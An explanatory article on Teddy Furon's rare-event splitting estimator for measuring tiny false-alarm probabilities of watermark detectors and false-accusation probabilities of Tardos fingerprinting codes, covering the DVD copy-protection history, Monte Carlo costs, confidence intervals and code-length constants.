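# Teddy Furon's rare-event estimation of watermark false-alarm probabilities

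## Why a very small false-alarm probability is hard to establish

A digital watermark is a mark hidden in an image, a film or other content by changing the content too slightly for people to notice. A detector, a program that holds the secret key, can later look for the mark. In zero-bit watermarking the mark carries no message, so the detector decides only whether it is present. The detector can miss a mark that is there (a false negative) or report one in content that never carried it (a false positive, or false alarm).

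Teddy Furon is a French watermarking researcher at Inria, the national institute for digital science. He leads its Artishau team, which works on the security, traceability and auditing of AI (Donikian, 2025, *Panorama de la R&D à Inria pour les industries culturelles et créatives*). From 2008 he worked on measuring false alarms that happen less than once in a million trials with Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader, two statisticians who specialised in rare event analysis, the study of events too infrequent to wait for. Engineers already used such methods to estimate how often communication networks lose packets. In *Experimental Assessment of the Reliability for Watermarking and Fingerprinting Schemes*, Cérou, Furon and Guyader (2008) guessed that watermarking researchers had overlooked these tools because most of those researchers came from image processing. Watermarking problems later motivated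 new statistical theory by Cérou, del Moral and colleagues (2012), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation*.

### The detector and its threshold

Furon, Jégourel and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of False Alarm for a Zero-Bit Watermarking Technique*, describe a detector that first extracts L numbers, called features, from the content and stores them in a vector x. It then computes a single score s(x), which is higher the more the content looks watermarked, and declares a watermark if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The detector uses the secret key to extract the features, to compute the score, or both.

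A common score is the normalized correlation, the cosine of the angle between x and a secret vector u. Content triggers the detector when its features point in nearly the same direction as u. Some detectors ignore the sign of the correlation, so they also trigger when the features point in nearly the opposite direction.

The false-alarm probability is the probability that s(x) > τ when the content carries no watermark. Once the designer has fixed the features and the score, it depends only on τ, and the task is to find the probability for each threshold. Raising τ makes false alarms rarer, but the detector then misses more marks, especially in compressed, cropped or deliberately attacked content. The task is easier because it involves only unmarked content, so a designer can study the false-alarm probability without knowing how the mark is embedded, even before the embedding method is finished.

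Furon and the statisticians called a watermarking technique reliable if its errors are very rare and someone has shown that their probability lies below a stated level. A detector with a true false-alarm probability of one in a billion does not meet this definition if that figure is only its designer's belief. A buyer cannot tell such a detector from one whose false-alarm probability is a thousand times higher.

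### One false alarm in 400 hours

The 2008 paper uses the plan to protect films on DVD as an example of this difficulty. The American film studios, consumer-electronics manufacturers and members of the computer industry formed the Copy Protection Technical Working Group in 1996. *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (Bloom, Cox and colleagues, 1999) describes the group's work. Under the plan, DVD recorders would contain a watermark detector and refuse to copy a film marked "copy never". The group called for proposals in July 1997, and eleven companies responded.

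A false alarm in such a recorder stops people from doing something they are entitled to do. Cérou and colleagues mention a holiday film that its owner's device rejects. Bloom and colleagues give a worse case, in which a few seconds of the Super Bowl happen to trigger the detector and nobody can record the game, because every recorder runs the same test on the same broadcast.

The working group tolerated at most one false alarm in 400 hours of video. A detector that makes one decision every ten seconds makes 144,000 decisions in that time, so the permitted false-alarm probability was 1 in 144,000, or roughly 10⁻⁵. This requirement is modest by the standards of the field, yet Cérou and colleagues calculated that measuring the probability accurately would require about 40,000 hours of unmarked video, which is more than four years of footage.

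They added that none of the proposals could guarantee this level at the time. But Morimoto (1997), in *IBM DataHiding Proposal*, rated IBM's system as fully satisfying the requirement and promised one false alarm in 28,000 hours, a probability of 10⁻⁷ per decision. The number came from a mathematical model of the detector. Measuring it to within about 10% would have taken a billion decisions, or more than 300 years of video. Pioneer, describing a DVD watermark in a Japanese technical article, put the probability at 10⁻¹² or less per detection and withheld the details as confidential. At one decision every ten seconds, such a detector would average less than one false alarm every 300,000 years. Both figures may have been correct, but no one could check them by playing video to a detector and waiting for false alarms.

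### The cost of counting

The simplest way to estimate a probability, known as plain Monte Carlo, is to run many random trials and count how often the event occurs. Suppose the true false-alarm probability is p, and a tester runs the detector on n independent pieces of unmarked content and counts k false alarms. The estimate k/n is right on average and has variance p(1 − p)/n.

What matters for a tiny probability is the size of the error relative to p. An error of 0.0001 is negligible if p is one half and disastrous if p is one in a million. Dividing the standard deviation of the estimate by p gives the relative standard deviation:

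√(p(1 − p)/n) / p ≈ 1/√(pn)

The relative standard deviation is approximately 1/√(pn) because 1 − p is almost 1. Since pn is the expected number of false alarms, precision depends almost entirely on how many false alarms occur. A relative standard deviation of 10% requires pn = 100, or n = 100/p. At the DVD limit of 1 in 144,000, this is 14.4 million decisions, or 40,000 hours of content. At p = 10⁻⁶ it is 100 million decisions, and each further tenfold reduction in p requires ten times as many.

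A tester who needs only an upper bound on p can run fewer trials. If n independent trials produce no false alarms, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the DVD limit, this means testing 1,200 hours (50 days) of video without a false alarm. A detector that only just meets the limit would be expected to raise three false alarms in that time and would almost certainly fail, so this method works for detectors that are much better than the limit requires. The number of trials needed also still grows in inverse proportion to the probability being confirmed. Confirming a probability below 10⁻⁶ takes three million trials without a false alarm, and confirming Pioneer's figure takes three trillion.

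Faster computers and many detectors running side by side shorten the wait, but the supply of content is also a limit, because the formula assumes independent trials and successive ten-second stretches of one film resemble each other. Testing the same images with many keys does not solve this. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, warns that its 60,000 scores, from 600 images and 100 keys, do not amount to 60,000 independent images. The count is also valid for only one version of the detector, so a designer who changes the features or the score has to start again. Furon and colleagues note that this slows down fine-tuning.

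### Formulas, approximations and bounds

An alternative is to calculate the false-alarm probability from the distribution of the score on unmarked content, as the area under its density curve to the right of τ. Furon and colleagues consider this almost never possible in practice. Simple statistical models of the content do not match real images, and realistic ones make the calculation intractable.

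Small mismatches between the model and real scores matter a great deal at these probabilities. IBM's proposal lists thresholds as multiples of the normal spread of scores from unmarked video. In the version with four hidden bits, a threshold of 5.3 corresponds to a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵, 5.8 to 10⁻⁶ and 6.2 to 10⁻⁷. If real films spread the scores 10% more widely than the model assumes, a threshold of 6.2 performs like one of about 5.6, and the probability is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, more than ten times the value in the table. Counting false alarms in a test on a few thousand frames would probably not reveal the problem, since there would most likely be none in either case.

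Many researchers avoided modelling the content in detail by relying on the central limit theorem. A score is often a sum of many roughly independent features, and the distribution of such a sum tends towards a Gaussian, whose tail is easy to compute. Cérou and colleagues call this use of the theorem "abusive". The sum's distribution approaches the Gaussian quickly near the average but slowly in the tail, where false alarms occur.

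The Berry–Esséen theorem, which the paper cites, limits the gap between the true distribution and the Gaussian. For L independent features with the same distribution, the gap is at most a constant a little under one half, times a number that measures how lopsided or heavy-tailed the features are (never less than 1), divided by √L. With 10,000 features, the theorem can at best guarantee an error of no more than about 0.005, which is too large to distinguish a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻³.

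The actual error can go in either direction. Suppose a score adds up 100 independent features, each with an exponential distribution, so that most values are small and a few are large. The sum exceeds its average by more than five standard deviations with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The Gaussian formula gives 3 × 10⁻⁷, so a detector designed using that formula would produce 20 times as many false alarms as promised.

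For the normalized correlation, the Gaussian approximation instead overestimates the false-alarm probability. This is one of the few cases where the probability can be computed exactly, provided that the feature vector of unmarked content is equally likely to point in any direction. With 20 features, a threshold of 0.95 and a detector that ignores the sign of the correlation, the exact probability is 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. The Gaussian approximation gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than 400,000 times too high.

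An upper bound such as Chernoff's gives a number that the tail probability cannot exceed, so any error is in a known direction. If that number is low enough, the detector is reliable in Furon's sense, provided the assumptions about the content hold. Cérou and colleagues therefore prefer bounds to the Gaussian approximation, but they note that a bound is usually close to the true probability only for a narrow range of settings. Earlier authors had derived lower and upper bounds on the false-alarm probability of the normalized correlation. In the example with 20 features, these are roughly 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than nine orders of magnitude apart. A designer who relies on the upper bound is safe but sets the threshold higher than necessary, so the detector misses marks it could have found.

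A similar difficulty arose with the detector that Furon and a colleague built for BOWS-2, an international contest in breaking a watermark. This detector compares the content with several secret vectors and keeps the strongest correlation. Adding up the vectors' individual false-alarm probabilities gives an upper bound (the union bound), which is exact only if no content can trigger two vectors at once. For a given secret key, Furon and colleagues found no way to evaluate the probability except by experiment. They used their own method, which estimates several larger probabilities and multiplies them instead of measuring the tiny one directly.

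### Claims that nobody can check

Furon and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the false-alarm probabilities published in their field were either high and measured accurately or low and measured very badly.

They thought this was why watermarks were so difficult to benchmark and why every attempt to standardize them had failed by then. Benchmarks usually rank watermarks by robustness, meaning how well the mark survives compression, cropping and attack. Lowering the detection threshold makes a technique more robust but also causes more false alarms. The designers of the second-place technique can therefore say that theirs raises fewer false alarms than the winner, and that a fair test would have set every technique to the same false-alarm probability. If the probabilities are below 10⁻⁶, nobody can confirm or refute the claim that it raises fewer false alarms.

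The claim about benchmarks is hard to dispute, since it follows from the trade-off and the number of trials that counting requires. The claim about standards is the authors' interpretation, and others involved in the DVD effort gave different reasons. When the talks on a DVD watermark collapsed, a film-industry executive blamed the computer and electronics companies. People in those industries replied that none of the proposals had proved viable after months of testing, according to CDRinfo's *Industry blamed for missing content-protection deadline*. Marlin Blizinsky, a Microsoft lawyer who voted against the watermark proposal, said his two main concerns were the cost of putting the technology in place and its effect on the user's machine. Unverifiable false-alarm figures may have made agreement harder, but they were probably not the only obstacle, and measuring them better would not have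 lowered the cost of the detectors.

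## How the splitting estimator works and how accurate it is

Cérou, Furon and Guyader avoided the long wait for a false alarm by breaking it into a series of short experiments. Take a set of rising thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_N, the last of which is the detector's own threshold τ. Content that scores above τ also scores above all the lower thresholds, so the false-alarm probability is a product:

P(s > τ) = P(s > τ₁) × P(s > τ₂ | s > τ₁) × … × P(s > τ_N | s > τ_{N−1})

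The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first is the share of unmarked content above one threshold that also exceeds the next. If every factor is one half, 20 of them multiply to about one in a million, and 2,500 independent trials are enough to estimate each with a relative standard deviation of 2%. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the idea to the 1950s, when physicists used it to study particle transmission.

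Nobody knows in advance where to put the thresholds, because that would require knowing the probabilities. The later factors are also hard to estimate, because doing so requires content that already scores very high, which is as hard to find as a false alarm.

### One run, step by step

The splitting estimator deals with both by evolving a population of n particles. In zero-bit watermarking, each particle is a feature vector that stands for a piece of unmarked content. The user chooses n and a smaller number k, often half of n. A run then goes as follows:

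1. Draw n particles at random from the assumed distribution of unmarked content, and compute their scores.
2. Set the next threshold at the k-th highest score.
3. Keep the k best particles and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors until there are n particles again, and change each copy slightly at random.
5. Score the changed copies. Where a change has taken a copy below the threshold, undo it.
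6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the k-th highest score is above τ. Count the particles that score above τ, and call this number k'.

If the run has N stages, including the last, the estimate is

(k/n)^(N−1) × k'/n

Every stage except the last contributes the same factor, k/n, and the variance of the estimate is smallest when all the factors are equal. The program makes about nN detector calls. With k/n = 1/2, estimating a false-alarm probability ten times smaller takes three or four more stages, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need ten times as many trials.

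A run also records its thresholds. Unmarked content scores above the j-th threshold with a probability of about (k/n)^j, so a single run gives the designer the false-alarm probability for a range of thresholds.

The method requires a way to draw particles from the assumed distribution and a random modification, of adjustable strength, that leaves this distribution unchanged. If the modification tended to push particles towards higher scores, too many would pass the next threshold and the estimate would be too high.

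Both are easy to meet when the features are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The program draws a fresh vector g of the same kind and replaces x with

z = (x + μg) / √(1 + μ²)

where μ is the strength. Adding μg raises the variance of each feature to 1 + μ², and the division brings it back to 1. Cérou and Guyader's proofs also ask that the modification be reversible, meaning that under the assumed distribution a move from one vector to another is as common as the move back. The Gaussian modification has this property. Reversibility is what makes step 5 legitimate: the moves that would have left the region above the threshold balance those that would have entered it, so blocking both leaves the distribution inside the region as it was.

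### A test with a known answer

Cérou and colleagues tried the estimator on the 20-feature example with a threshold of 0.95, using Gaussian features and the absolute normalized correlation, |x·u|/‖x‖, with u of length 1. A false alarm occurs when x lies within about 18 degrees of u or of the opposite direction. Since all directions are equally likely, the exact false-alarm probability is the share of them that falls in these two cones:

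I(1 − τ²; (L − 1)/2, 1/2)

Here L is 20 and I is the regularized incomplete beta function. The result is about 4.704 × 10⁻¹¹.

Halving 1 repeatedly gives 5.82 × 10⁻¹¹ after 34 steps, slightly above the true value. A typical run with k/n = 1/2 therefore has 34 full halvings and a last partial stage in which about 81% of the particles score above 0.95, so N is 35 in the formula.

The researchers ran the estimator 1,000 times with 12,800 particles per run. Each run took about 430,000 detector calls, and every estimate was between 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 6.0 × 10⁻¹¹. The lowest estimate was 23% below the true probability and the highest was 28% above it, with a relative standard deviation below 10% across the runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than 2 × 10¹² calls for the same precision, over four million times as many.

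The researchers repeated the test with k/n = 3/4. Keeping more particles at each stage makes the thresholds rise more slowly, so a run had 82 full stages and took about a million calls. The results were closer together, between 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ and 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹. For a quick order-of-magnitude estimate, they recommended k/n = 1/2 and about 2,000 particles, which takes 68,000 calls.

The method also works for far smaller probabilities and for missed marks. In another experiment, with 4,000 features, Cérou and colleagues measured how fast both kinds of error become rarer as the number of features grows. They allowed up to 200 halvings, enough to reach a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. For missed marks, each particle was a pair of vectors, one for the content and one for the noise added by an attacker, and the thresholds went down instead of up. The measured curves had the same shape as the theoretical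 ones, where those existed, but were slightly off. The researchers attributed this partly to the small population of 3,200 particles and partly to having too few features for the theory to apply exactly.

### How much to change the particles

The good results depended on a suitable modification strength, μ, which the researchers first found by hand. For the 20-feature test they used μ = 0.2, which moves a particle by about a fifth of its length. They then tried 0.7 and 0.01, and both failed.

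At 0.7, a particle moves by about 60% of its length. A move this large does no harm in the early stages, when the region above the threshold is large. Later the region is so small that nearly every changed copy falls outside it, and the program undoes the change. By the last stages the program was rejecting every change, which left only old particles and their exact copies, so the thresholds stopped rising and never reached 0.95.

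At 0.01, each change moved a particle by only 1% of its length, so the copies scored almost the same as their originals. The population could not reach scores much higher than the best one in the initial draw. The thresholds climbed to about that score and stayed there, as if the researchers had run plain Monte Carlo with only 6,400 trials. The rejection rate did not reveal the problem, because the program rejected few changes.

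In both cases the estimate was first too high, then too low. While the thresholds were still rising, the program overestimated the probability of exceeding them because it kept selecting from the same few particles. Once the thresholds stopped rising, it still multiplied the estimate by k/n at every stage, so the estimate for that fixed threshold shrank towards zero. The second error is the dangerous one because it makes a detector look better than it is.

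To fix this, the program adjusts μ during the run. It starts with μ = 1, and if more than 70% of the changes at a stage are rejected, it divides μ by 1.1 and repeats the stage. The particles therefore always move about as far as the current threshold allows, but the number of detector calls is no longer known beforehand.

Tuning μ does not help if the region above the threshold is in separate pieces that small changes cannot connect. In the 2008 test, the region consists of two cones pointing in opposite directions, but they are identical, so the estimate would be right even if all the particles ended up in one of them. If the pieces had different shapes, losing all the particles in one piece early on could make the estimate wrong without any visible sign.

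### How far to trust a single run

For a large population, the relative variance of the estimate is at least

(1/n) × [(N − 1)(n − k)/k + (n − k')/k']

For the test with 12,800 particles and k/n = 1/2, the formula gives a relative standard deviation of 5.2%. The measured errors shrank with n as the formula predicts, even for small populations, but they were larger than predicted. In 2008 the researchers could not say how large this gap would be for another detector, though they suspected that it depended on the score.

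Their 2012 work with the mathematician Pierre Del Moral accounts for the gap. Its formula, as restated by Cérou and Guyader, adds further terms to those above. These measure how much a particle's chance of reaching the final threshold still depends on its position before its latest change, and they vanish only if each change makes the particle independent of that position. Real copies stay close to their originals, so 12,800 particles carry less information than 12,800 independent ones. The 2012 work also showed that adaptive thresholds give the lowest possible variance in an idealized version of the method, where this independence holds. Cérou and Guyader later proved, without the idealization, that for large populations adaptive thresholds are as precise as fixed thresholds in the best possible positions.

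The estimate is also slightly too high on average, with a relative bias of about N(n − k)/(kn). Furon and colleagues considered this "a nice property", since overestimating the probability of a disaster is safer than underestimating it. But in the test the bias is only 0.3%, far smaller than the spread between runs, so nearly half of all runs give a value below the true one. The lowest of the 1,000 results was 23% too low. A single estimate is therefore not an upper bound, and a vendor could run the program several times and publish the lowest figure.

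A proper confidence interval required a lot of computation. The estimates follow a Gaussian distribution when the population is large enough, but the user has to check that it is and then measure the spread, which Cérou and colleagues thought would take about a hundred runs. The mean plus two standard deviations is then an upper limit with 97.7% confidence.

They advised k/n = 3/4 as the quickest way to reach the Gaussian regime, but their results do not clearly support this. The estimates passed a test for a Gaussian distribution at 6,400 particles with k/n = 3/4, and only at 12,800 with k/n = 1/2. But a run with 3/4 has more than twice as many stages, so 6,400 particles at 3/4 took about 525,000 detector calls, compared with about 435,000 for 12,800 particles at 1/2.

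As a shortcut, they also suggested doing several runs and seeing how many full stages most of them take. With k/n = 1/2 and at least 800 particles, more than two thirds of the runs stopped after 34 full stages, which puts the probability between 2.91 × 10⁻¹¹ and 5.82 × 10⁻¹¹. The shortcut is less informative if the true probability is near the edge of such an interval, because the runs then split between two counts.

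### Discarding one particle at a time

A variant of the method gives a confidence interval from one run. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2010), in *Estimation de quantiles extrêmes et de probabilités d'événements rares*, discard only the particle with the lowest score at each step. That score becomes the new threshold. The program picks one of the remaining particles at random, copies it and modifies the copy many times, until it is practically independent of the original. If the threshold passes τ after M such steps, the estimate is

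(1 − 1/n)^M

If the new particles are independent, M follows a Poisson distribution with mean n ln(1/p), where p is the true probability. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and its relative standard deviation is about √(ln(1/p)/n). A 95% confidence interval runs from the estimate divided by e^(2√(ln(1/p)/n)) to the estimate multiplied by that factor, with the estimate used in place of p.

For p = 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1,000 particles, the relative standard deviation is 15% and the interval extends a factor of 1.36 either way. A run takes about 24,000 steps. If each replacement takes 20 modifications, which Walter (2014) describes as usual in *Moving Particles*, the run needs about 480,000 detector calls, slightly more than a run of the original method with 12,800 particles. The variant therefore does not clearly require less computation. Its advantage is that the user knows how large the error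 is, provided the modifications are thorough enough.

Its steps also have to run in sequence, which makes it slow on computers with many processors. Walter showed that each particle can instead move separately, jumping to a random higher score until it passes τ. In the ideal case, the number of jumps per particle is again Poisson, with mean ln(1/p), or only about 24 in the test. Another solution is to average several parallel runs, which works because the estimate is unbiased. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2019) point this out in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* and prove, without assuming perfect independence, that the errors become Gaussian. Their proof is for random processes that evolve over time, such as the movement of a molecule, not for fixed feature vectors.

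Recent work on a different problem suggests that discarding one particle at a time makes the estimator more sensitive to particles being modified too little. In *Hash-augmented adaptive multilevel splitting Monte Carlo algorithm*, Golikov, Sukhov and colleagues (2026) use splitting to compute very small p-values for comparisons between two groups of data. They checked their 95% confidence intervals against exact values as small as 2.1 × 10⁻²⁴³. For one of their two statistical tests, reliable intervals required about ten times as many accepted changes per particle when discarding one particle at a time as when modifying the whole population.

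Splitting can break down when the score takes only a few distinct values. If most particles have the same score, no threshold separates the better-scoring half from the rest. Golikov and colleagues solve this by giving each particle an extra, essentially random number that breaks ties. A watermark detector whose score is a count of matching bits could have the same problem and would probably need a similar fix.

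### The assumed distribution

None of these refinements removes the method's main limitation, which Furon and colleagues stated in 2009. The estimate is accurate only if the statistical model of the features matches reality. In the 20-feature test the model matched by construction, because the program drew the features from the distribution that the exact formula assumes. The 1,000 runs show that the estimator works, but they did not test how any detector behaves on real images.

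The first stage could use real images, since the user can run the detector on a few thousand of them. The later stages need to modify images at random without changing their distribution, which requires a good model of that distribution. In 2009 the team was looking into whether the estimator could work on images directly.

Until then, a confidence interval covers only the error from simulation. If real features varied 10% more along the secret vector than in other directions, the true false-alarm probability in the test would be 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. An estimator that assumed equal variation would still return values around 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, about five times too low. Adding particles would reduce the spread of those values but would not correct this error.

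## The probability of accusing an innocent customer

In fingerprinting, a film seller hides a different sequence of symbols in each customer's copy and, when a copy turns up on a file-sharing site, reads its sequence to find out who leaked it. The designer chooses the distribution of these symbols, whereas nobody knows exactly what distribution the features of real images follow.

Meerwald and Furon's *Iterative Single Tardos Decoder with Controlled Probability of False Positive* describes how to do this without watermarking the whole film again for every sale. The seller cuts the film into m blocks, such as scenes, and prepares two versions of each block, one with a hidden 0 and one with a hidden 1. The server then sends each customer the versions whose hidden bits form that customer's sequence. The film takes up twice the storage, but the seller does all the watermarking in advance. AACS,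 the protection standard for Blu-ray discs, uses the same technique.

Dishonest customers can defeat a simple serial number by colluding. They compare their copies and assemble a pirated one from blocks of each, so that its sequence matches no customer's. But if all of them hold the same version of a block, the pirated copy must contain that version, because they lack the watermarking key needed to make the other one.

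### The Tardos code and its two errors

Gábor Tardos published a code in 2003 that traces colluders despite this mixing. For each block i, the designer draws a secret probability p_i from the density 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which is highest near 0 and 1. Each customer's i-th symbol is then 1 with probability p_i, independently of all other symbols.

When a pirated copy appears, the seller compares its sequence with every customer's and computes a score for each customer. Furon and his colleagues used the scoring rule from *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes* (Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik, 2007). Let q be the probability that a customer receives the symbol found in the pirated copy at a given position. A customer who has that symbol gains √((1 − q)/q) points, and a customer who has the other symbol loses √(q/(1 − q)). A match therefore adds more points when the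 symbol is rare. If q is 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point.

An innocent customer's score averages 0, because gains and losses cancel, and has a standard deviation of √m, where m is the number of symbols in the code. According to Simone and Škorić (2011), *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes*, the colluders' scores add up to 2m/π on average, whatever their strategy. With 1,000 symbols and four colluders, each colluder scores about 159 on average, which is about five standard deviations above the innocent average. Eight colluders would score half as much each, and restoring the same separation would take four times as many symbols. The required code length therefore grows with the square of the number of colluders, c.

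The seller accuses every customer whose score exceeds a threshold. The seller accuses any given innocent customer with probability ε₁, and accuses none of the colluders with probability ε₂.

To estimate ε₁ with the splitting estimator, Cérou and colleagues used code sequences as particles. The random modification picks a fraction of the positions and redraws the symbol at each one using that position's probability p_i. This preserves the distribution of the sequences exactly, because the designer defined it. The pirated sequence stays fixed, and the colluders made it without knowing the innocent customer's sequence, so the estimate does not depend on how they mixed their copies or damaged the watermark afterwards. Estimating ε₂, however, requires an assumption about their strategy.

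### How long the code has to be

A film has room for only so many symbols, so designers want the shortest code that keeps both errors rare. In theory the required length is

m = A c² ln(1/ε₁)

and research on Tardos codes has concentrated on lowering the constant A. Cérou and colleagues measured it for two to four colluders and codes of 100 to 600 symbols. Their simulated colluders took each block from one of their copies at random. To allow comparison with earlier work, they kept Tardos's own link between the errors, ε₂ = ε₁^(c/4).

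For each pirated copy, one run of the estimator gave the thresholds for a series of values of ε₁. The researchers repeated this with new copies and averaged the thresholds. Averaging the probabilities instead would probably have given somewhat higher values, since a few unfavourable copies and keys account for a large share of false accusations. For missed colluders, each particle was a set of c sequences and a list of which colluder supplied each block. The curves for the two errors crossed at the lowest error level the code could reach.

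The required length rose almost exactly linearly with c² ln(1/ε₁), and A was about 8.0. This value of A uses Tardos's definition of a miss, in which the colluders' average score falls below the threshold. The average is convenient for proofs but overcounts misses, because one colluder's score can exceed the threshold even when the average does not. When Cérou and colleagues used the colluders' highest score instead, A fell to 7.6, and codes against three colluders became about 100 symbols shorter.

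They compared these results with three theoretical values: 50 from Tardos's analysis in symmetric form, 19.7 from a Chernoff bound and 9.9 from a Gaussian approximation. For three colluders and ε₁ = 10⁻¹⁰, a constant of 50 gives a code length of about 10,400 symbols, and a constant of 8.0 gives about 1,660.

The improvement is probably smaller than this comparison suggests. Škorić and colleagues give a proven constant of π² (about 9.9), only about a quarter above the measured 8.0, and Simone and Škorić's Gaussian formula gives 4.9.

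That last figure applies to a seller who accepts missing all the colluders about half the time. Tardos sets a far stricter limit on misses. With four colluders, he makes ε₂ equal to ε₁, so a seller who wants at most one false accusation in 10¹⁰ must also use a code that misses all the colluders no more often than that. Simone and Škorić call this "highly unusual" for content distribution, where a good chance of catching someone is already a deterrent.

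The colluders in the 2008 experiment also used a fixed, simple strategy. Furon, Pérez-Freire and colleagues (2009) repeated the measurement in *Estimating the minimal length of Tardos code*, using the strategy that leaves the least information in the pirated copy about any colluder's sequence. They fitted the line m = A c² ln(1/ε₁) + B to codes of up to 600 symbols. The last column below follows from their fitted values.

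| Colluders | A | B | ε₁ reached with 600 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 | −180 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 7.1 | −265 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 6.6 | −340 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

These error levels are far above the 10⁻¹⁰ that a seller with a million customers might need, so the length for such a seller is an extrapolation. Extending the results to larger groups is also uncertain. The value of A falls as the group grows, but Furon and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real trend, and they could compute the worst strategy only for small groups. That strategy is the worst in terms of information, but it may not be the worst against this particular score. A simple majority vote among the colluders gave nearly the same values of A (7.2, 7.0 and 6.7).

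Errors in reading the watermark had a larger effect. With three colluders, A rose from 7.6 to 9.3 when 5% of the symbols were wrong, and to 11.6 when 10% were. The theoretical bounds on length exceed the measured lengths partly because they cover every strategy the colluders might choose, not only those the researchers simulated.

### Accusing the customer with the highest score

Cérou and colleagues doubted that a seller could choose the code length in practice, since it depends on the length of the film and on how many symbols the watermark can hide. Calculating a suitable threshold for every length might also be complicated. They proposed accusing the customer with the highest score and reporting the probability that an innocent customer would score at least as high, given the sequence in the pirated copy. The splitting estimator can compute this probability.

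The paper's conclusion describes the result as the probability that the accused "is indeed innocent". This mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The result is the probability that an innocent customer would score as high as the accused did. The probability that a customer with such a score is innocent also depends on how many innocent customers there are and how well the code exposes colluders.

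Suppose a million innocent customers bought the film, and each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ of reaching the highest score. The probability that any of them reaches it is at most 10⁻⁴. If the individual probability is 10⁻⁷, it becomes

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

For nearly one film in ten, at least one innocent customer would reach this score by chance, even though the probability for any particular innocent customer is one in ten million, a figure that would sound conclusive to a judge.

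The probability that an accused customer is innocent differs from this 9.5% because it also depends on how likely colluders are to reach the score. Suppose there are also three colluders, each with an even chance of reaching it. On average, 1.5 colluders and 0.1 innocent customers do, so about 6% of the customers who reach the score are innocent. If the code is too short and each colluder has only a 1% chance, the average number of colluders falls to 0.03, and 77% of the customers who reach the score are innocent. The reported probability would be 10⁻⁷ in both cases.

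Meerwald and Furon give a formula for the true probability of innocence:

1 / (1 + c eˢ/(n − c))

Here n is the number of customers, and eˢ is how many times more likely the pirated sequence is if the customer is a colluder than if they are innocent. The formula requires the number of colluders and their strategy, which the seller does not know, so for practical use Meerwald and Furon went back to simulating innocent scores. They still described the result as the "probability of being an innocent", and the presentation *Tardos fingerprinting code* has a similar phrase in its subtitle. The name is misleading, but the calculation is sound as a limit on false accusations.

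### A threshold for each pirated copy

In a longer paper, *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes*, Meerwald and Furon (2011) divide the probability of accusing anyone innocent by the number of customers. For a million customers and an overall limit of 10⁻⁴, each innocent customer must have a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰ of exceeding the threshold.

Their program finds this threshold after the pirated copy is found. It generates new sequences from the secret probabilities p_i and scores them against the copy. These sequences can stand for innocent customers because the seller never gave them to anyone. With 300 symbols there are about 10⁵⁰ typical sequences, so it is practically impossible for one to match a real customer's sequence by accident. The program uses the variant of the splitting estimator that discards one particle at a time, which also gives a confidence interval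 for the threshold. Meerwald and Furon used the upper end of the interval to protect innocent customers, since simulation error is then more likely to make the threshold too high than too low.

They checked the results by counting false accusations directly. In one experiment they allowed a 10⁻³ probability of accusing anyone among a million innocent customers, or 10⁻⁹ per customer, and simulated 10,000 pirated copies for each setting. This gave about 10¹⁰ innocent scores, in which about ten false accusations would be expected, and the observed rate agreed with the intended one. For an overall limit of 10⁻⁴ they ran 30,000 tests, in which only about three false accusations would be expected, too few to reveal a moderate error in the threshold.

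In the same experiments, the symmetric Tardos score needed a code of about 864 symbols against three colluders and 5,248 against eight, for an overall error rate of 10⁻³. The code lengths for all the group sizes tested correspond to a constant A between about 4 and 5, close to the Gaussian value of 4.9. The constant is lower mainly because the limit on misses is more lenient.

Meerwald and Furon further reduced these lengths to 584 and 2,688 symbols by scoring groups of customers together. Scoring groups requires much stricter thresholds, because a million customers form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. With an overall limit of 10⁻⁴, the probability that an innocent pair exceeds the threshold must be at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. For groups of five, the largest they considered, the limit is about 10⁻³². Plain Monte Carlo could not estimate probabilities this small.

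Finding the thresholds took more than half of the computing time in these experiments. In the earlier tests with 10,000 customers, tracing the colluders took up to 50 seconds, mostly spent on thresholds. Scoring all the customers once took 0.04 seconds. The simulation takes a smaller share of the time when there are more customers to score.

### Calculating the tail without simulation

Simone and Škorić computed similarly small probabilities numerically. An innocent customer's score is a sum of m independent contributions, and a Fourier transform turns the addition of independent quantities into multiplication. They therefore transformed the distribution of one contribution, raised the transform to the power m and transformed it back. This gives the Gaussian tail plus a series of corrections that shrink as the code gets longer. The method has no sampling error, but codes of fewer than 100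 symbols need many correction terms and long computations.

Their results show that the Gaussian approximation can err in either direction. In an example with majority voting, it overestimates the probability of accusing an innocent customer at moderate thresholds. Beyond a certain threshold, it underestimates that probability, because the true value falls much more slowly than the Gaussian estimate. This threshold is higher for longer codes.

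These calculations do not directly check the constants of 8.0 and 7.6, because Simone and Škorić used a slightly different distribution for p_i, with fewer values near 0 and 1. They changed it because a match on a very rare symbol in Tardos's original binary code can add an enormous number of points, which makes the series converge badly. They later extended the method to missed colluders in *False Negative probabilities in Tardos codes* (2012).

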